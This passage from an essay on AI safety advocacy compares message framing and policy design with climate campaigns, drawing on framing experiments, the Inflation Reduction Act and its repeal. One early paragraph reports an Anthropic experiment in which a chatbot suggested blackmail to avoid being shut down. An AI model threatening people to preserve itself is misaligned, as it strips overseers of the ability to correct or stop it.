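Evidence about policymakers is hard to interpret because their trust often follows their politics. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field, so policymakers see AI safety as something to embrace or push back against. An official who already opposes regulation may cite a group's funding as the reason for ignoring it, when they would have ignored it anyway. Better evidence would come from officials who were sympathetic until they learned who was behind a campaign.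 No such case involving an AI safety group has become public.

A movement can lose sight of its priorities without outsiders noticing. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the same research, and it reached 10 million views. The new title may have been defensible, but a campaigner who is repeatedly rewarded this way can start choosing subjects for the audience they attract rather than their importance.

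ControlAI is a counterexample. It campaigned on deepfakes for about six months, then returned to extinction risk with a clearer demand than before. But its small staff agreed about what they feared. A movement that had recruited thousands of people to fight deepfakes would have found it much harder to change the subject.

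## What happened when climate advocates changed their frames?

For about two decades, climate campaigners have tried the approach that AI safety advocates are now considering. Many people found climate change too remote to worry about, so campaigners began to talk about asthma, jobs and national security as well as melting ice. The United States eventually passed a major climate law that didn't mention the climate in its name and had jobs as one of its main selling points. Researchers have tested these frames in many experiments, and new wording usually changed people's views much less than campaigners had hoped. Changing the policy itself sometimes had more effect, but it could also drive supporters away.

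### Health, security and a better society

In December 2010, researchers gave each of 1,127 Americans one of three articles about climate change. One stressed the environment, one public health and one national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger. 57% of its readers felt hopeful about a passage on redesigning towns so that people could walk, cycle and use public transport.

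The security article produced the most anger, especially among people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. Campaigners had expected this frame to win over conservatives. One of the two sentences that angered doubters most was about a Pentagon review that called global warming a "key issue." The researchers suggested that these readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to promote a cause they rejected. Only about 110 doubters would have read the security article, and the clicks measured feelings, not support for policies. An advocate who talks about China to win over people who dismiss AI risk could get the same reaction. Anger was associated with willingness to act in the British test of AI messages, but it won't help a campaign if people are angry at the campaigner.

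Linking two harms can even reduce concern about the nearer one. In another experiment, conservatives were less likely to agree that air pollution is harmful if the message alluded to man-made climate change. A parent who finds talk of an AI takeover ridiculous might similarly take a warning about chatbots less seriously if it also mentioned a takeover. Advocates who use an entry point openly run this risk, but hiding the larger fear would still be dishonest.

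In October 2020, a conjoint experiment tested climate messages on 7,512 people in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw five pairs of messages and chose the one in each pair that made them more likely to support climate policies. Health messages again had an advantage, except in Germany, where the result was unclear. Environmental messages, which campaigners had been trying to replace, had an advantage in all five countries. Economic messages made no clear difference, and messages about migration did badly everywhere. But among Americans who were unconcerned about climate change, environmental messages did badly, and health and economic messages did better.

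In most of the countries, people also preferred messages about effects on the world to messages about effects on themselves. This doesn't fit well with the theory that people will act only if a danger feels personal. However, as in the American test of AI messages, the forced choice couldn't show that any message increased support. The pandemic may also have made health more persuasive than usual.

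*Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain, Milfont and colleagues, 2015) examined a wider range of benefits with 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants imagined their country in 2050 after people had taken action on climate change. Those who expected more economic and scientific progress, or a more caring and moral community, were more willing to act. These expectations predicted action about as well as believing that climate change was important. They also predicted it among 908 people who doubted that humans significantly affect the climate. Expecting less pollution and disease was the weakest predictor, which doesn't fit well with the success of health messages.

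But Bain and colleagues found only correlations and didn't test any messages. People may expect climate action to make everything better because they already favour it. In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested for cause and effect by randomly assigning 1,664 Americans to read a case for climate policy based on reducing climate risks, helping the economy, building community or, in part of the study, improving health. The alternatives to the climate-risk argument had very weak effects, none statistically significant, even among climate sceptics.

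The argument about climate risk did no worse than the others, which could encourage people who want to state a catastrophic risk outright. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as their main argument. AI advocates can't assume that stating the risk outright would work as well for them, since extinction came last in both tests of AI messages. Bernauer and McGrath also suspected that participants had heard so many arguments about the climate that one more made little difference. Fewer people have firm views on AI, so frames may matter more there for now.

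Blunt language has also done well. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a trial with the protest movement Extinction Rebellion that showed adverts for local talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Some adverts politely asked people to register their interest, and others told them not to stand by idly. The blunt adverts got more clicks, particularly with a picture of a flood, but Shreedhar warns that the researchers couldn't tell who turned up. Floods are familiar, so the trial supports urgent language more than it supports leading with a catastrophe nobody has seen.

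### When opponents answer back

Most of these experiments tested messages without any opposing argument. In The Society Pages, the political scientist Johannes Urpelainen describes an experiment he ran with Michaël Aklin in 2010 on about 1,000 Americans. Support for wind and solar power rose among both conservatives and liberals when they read that it would create jobs or make the country energy independent. The gain disappeared if they also read any argument against it, even one on a different subject. For example, a warning about electricity prices could cancel out a message about energy independence. In a later experiment on fracking, opposing arguments also cancelled each other out in some combinations but not all.

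*Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) tested four frames on 1,591 Americans. Each participant read a made-up news article, and half of the articles ended with a short passage denying climate change. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how cutting emissions would affect the economy, national security, public health or "stewardship of God's creation". The table shows how much each frame changed the matching rating, compared with a brief neutral article.

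| Frame | Without the denial passage | With the denial passage |
|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunity | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| National security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Public health | +0.36 | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Christian stewardship | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.47 |

The economic and security effects are less impressive than they look because these participants had just read an article giving them the answer. When McCright and colleagues asked whether the country should cut its emissions aggressively, only the economic article significantly increased support. The odd result for Christian stewardship came entirely from non-religious participants and may be a fluke.

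The denial passage was less than half as long as the arguments it countered, yet it lowered belief in climate change and support for action. On the same seven-point scale, it reduced support for cutting emissions by about 0.6 points among the most conservative participants and had almost no effect on the most liberal. The sample was more liberal than the US population, so the average effect on Americans could be larger.

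An audience can also think of its own counter-argument. In a British experiment that McCright and colleagues summarise, promising jobs reduced support for expanding renewable energy, probably because people expected most of the jobs to go abroad. Stressing energy security increased support.

AI advocates can expect plenty of opposition because the industry's political committees have raised so much money. Testing a frame without an opposing message will therefore probably make it look more effective than it will be in a real campaign. Test It First could show half of a sample of parents its leaflet alone, and the other half the leaflet with a reply that testing would help China overtake American companies. If the leaflet kept its advantage despite the reply, the group would have much better reason to print it.

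### New words or a new policy?

People often use "framing" to mean both describing a policy differently and changing the policy itself. A campaigner who says a carbon tax will create jobs is only describing the tax differently. A legislator who spends the revenue on retraining coal miners has changed the policy in a way that gives the miners something.

*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested changes to the policy itself in two conjoint experiments with 2,476 Americans. The experiments used packages drawn from 40 climate, social and economic policies. Support for climate action rose when the package included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee, and rose most among people of colour. A summary by Climate Advocacy Lab puts the gain at 6 to 14 percentage points for a job guarantee,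 retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs.

That is a far better result than Bernauer and McGrath got from changing the argument, because a miner who gets a new job has a reason to support the package whatever he thinks about the climate. He also knows what he is getting, so nobody needs to mislead him.

But other people may dislike what the legislator adds. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked 2,521 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, about four climate policies. Some people saw the policies alone, and others saw each one paired with an extra measure. None of the pairings increased support:

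- Adding a pause on new environmental regulations, which conservatives were supposed to like, lowered support by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liberals liked the package less, and conservatives liked it no more.
- Adding a social justice measure lowered support by 0.05, because it put off conservatives without attracting liberals.
- Adding economic redistribution or better roads and railways made no significant difference.

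The result for economic redistribution seems to contradict Bergquist and colleagues. But the redistribution package mixed several measures, including higher taxes on the rich and a public health insurance option, and only one was about jobs. Marshall and colleagues also showed people one package at a time, while Bergquist and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* cites several studies in which bundling costly measures with compensation increased support across ideological groups. Together these findings suggest that compensating people for what a policy costs them is safer than adding something that appeals to one political side.

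Cost probably affects public support more than any of these changes. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) cite a finding that support for climate action drops by 20 percentage points when its cost rises from 1% to 2% of GDP. The six to 14 points gained from a jobs programme would not make up for that. This makes it less likely that a better frame could make a costly halt to AI development popular.

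For AI, changing the policy could mean giving parents a right to see how each chatbot performed in safety tests, or paying to retrain workers who lose their jobs if regulators delay a product. These parents and workers would then lose a benefit if legislators repealed the law.

### From the Green New Deal to the Inflation Reduction Act

In February 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution for a Green New Deal. According to Common Dreams (2020), it called climate change an "existential threat" and proposed a ten-year move to clean energy that would create millions of well-paid jobs. Its sponsors were thus open about wanting both to address climate change and to create jobs.

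In *Memo*, from the progressive polling group Data for Progress, McElwee, NoiseCat and colleagues reported that most voters supported the Green New Deal's individual policies. This didn't mean that they would support the whole plan after opponents had attacked it. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, support for the plan among conservative Republicans fell from 57% in December 2018 to 32% the following April, as more of them heard about it. The December question didn't mention that Democrats were behind the idea. Benegal and Green, in *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal*, point out that partisans may judge a proposal mainly by who made it. The Senate rejected the Green New Deal resolution 57 to 0 in March 2019, with most Democrats voting "present" in protest at how Republicans had brought it to a vote.

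Democrats passed their main climate law in August 2022 without any Republican votes. They needed the support of Joe Manchin, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia, who had rejected a larger bill partly because he feared inflation. They called the new bill the Inflation Reduction Act. It contained about $369 billion for energy and the climate, by the official estimate at the time. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to have a negligible short-term effect on inflation.

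The Inflation Reduction Act's name described the law poorly, but anyone who followed the news could have known that climate policy was one of its aims. President Biden called it the biggest step forward on climate ever when he signed it. A year later, he said he wished he had given it a different name.

Jobs were part of the policy as well as the message, because the law tied its subsidies to how companies treated workers. A large solar project could generally claim a tax credit worth 30% of its cost if the builders paid standard local wages and employed apprentices, but only 6% if they didn't.

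### Did the benefits create defenders?

Carbon prices often lack public support (Montfort et al., 2023), so many supporters of the Act preferred to begin with subsidies. They hoped that new factories and jobs would create a constituency that would defend the law even under a Republican government. Most of the announced private investment went to districts with Republican representatives.

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter urging their colleagues to protect energy tax credits, and four Republican senators sent a similar letter the next month. But in July Congress passed President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which repealed much of the climate law. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least 19 of the 21 signers voted for it.

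The defenders may still have softened the repeal. The House had wanted to deny credits to wind and solar projects that didn't start construction within 60 days. The final law gave developers a year to start, or until the end of 2027 to finish. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy lasted longer, although many Republicans had always liked nuclear and geothermal. The $7,500 credit for buying a new electric car ended that September.

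It is unclear why the benefits didn't protect more of the law. Many factories had not opened, so some of the promised jobs didn't exist yet. Few people seemed to connect the benefits with the law. In a *Washington Post* and University of Maryland poll a year after it passed, 71% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. Party loyalty probably mattered too, since Republicans wanted money for tax cuts and Trump had spent years attacking what he called the "Green New Scam". Opponents made the law a climate issue even though its name didn't mention the climate.

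By comparison, the Affordable Care Act had helped about 20 million people gain insurance by 2017, when a Republican attempt to repeal it failed by one vote in the Senate. People who might lose a doctor know what repeal would mean for them, whereas a solar company's tax credit is much less visible to the electrician it helps to employ. One success and one failure can't prove that visibility made the difference, but they suggest that a law's benefits need to reach people who will notice losing them.

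### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Climate advocates have an advantage that most AI advocates lack. Burning coal releases soot and sulphur along with carbon dioxide, so closing a coal plant helps both children with asthma and the climate, whichever of the two its neighbours campaigned for. There is no similar physical link between making companion chatbots safer and reducing the risk of losing control of AI. Legislators have to create a link by requiring tests for both in the same law, and they can later remove it.

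Even for coal, whether cleaner air also means less warming depends on the policy. A power company can fit a scrubber that removes most of the sulphur from its smoke but none of the carbon dioxide. Neighbours would get much of the cleaner air they wanted, but the plant could keep warming the planet for decades. Parental controls could likewise satisfy parents without changing frontier models.

Climate damage is also measurable and mostly gradual. If a country cuts its emissions by 10% instead of 20%, scientists can measure the shortfall, and the smaller cut still helps. Campaigners who lost the tax credits in 2025 can try again under another Congress, though more warming will have happened by then. AI advocates can't count the catastrophes they avoid, and if people permanently lost control of AI, a later Congress couldn't make up for a weak law. AI advocates therefore have more reason than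 climate advocates to worry about winning a popular measure that doesn't address the main danger.

AI risk advocates would also find it harder to create defenders for their policies. Climate subsidies give companies and workers something to protect, but a safety test mostly imposes costs on developers. Independent testers would have an interest in defending a testing law, though there would be few of them. However, regulators can reduce some of the largest AI risks by dealing with a small number of companies, without asking every household to change its car or heating. Large majorities already support independent safety standards. A modest testing law may therefore need much less reframing than a carbon tax.

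In an experiment with 2,145 people, messages about clean-energy jobs worked best when they came from business or environmental groups. People evidently didn't mind environmentalists talking about jobs. They may respond similarly to an AI safety group that openly discusses jobs, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a group hides its main concern.

AI also divides Americans less by party than climate change does, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say it is developing too fast. The Green New Deal lost much of its conservative support within a few months of becoming widely known as a Democratic plan. AI advocates who want a national law therefore have good reason to find Republican sponsors before they publicise the proposal, whichever harm they emphasise most.
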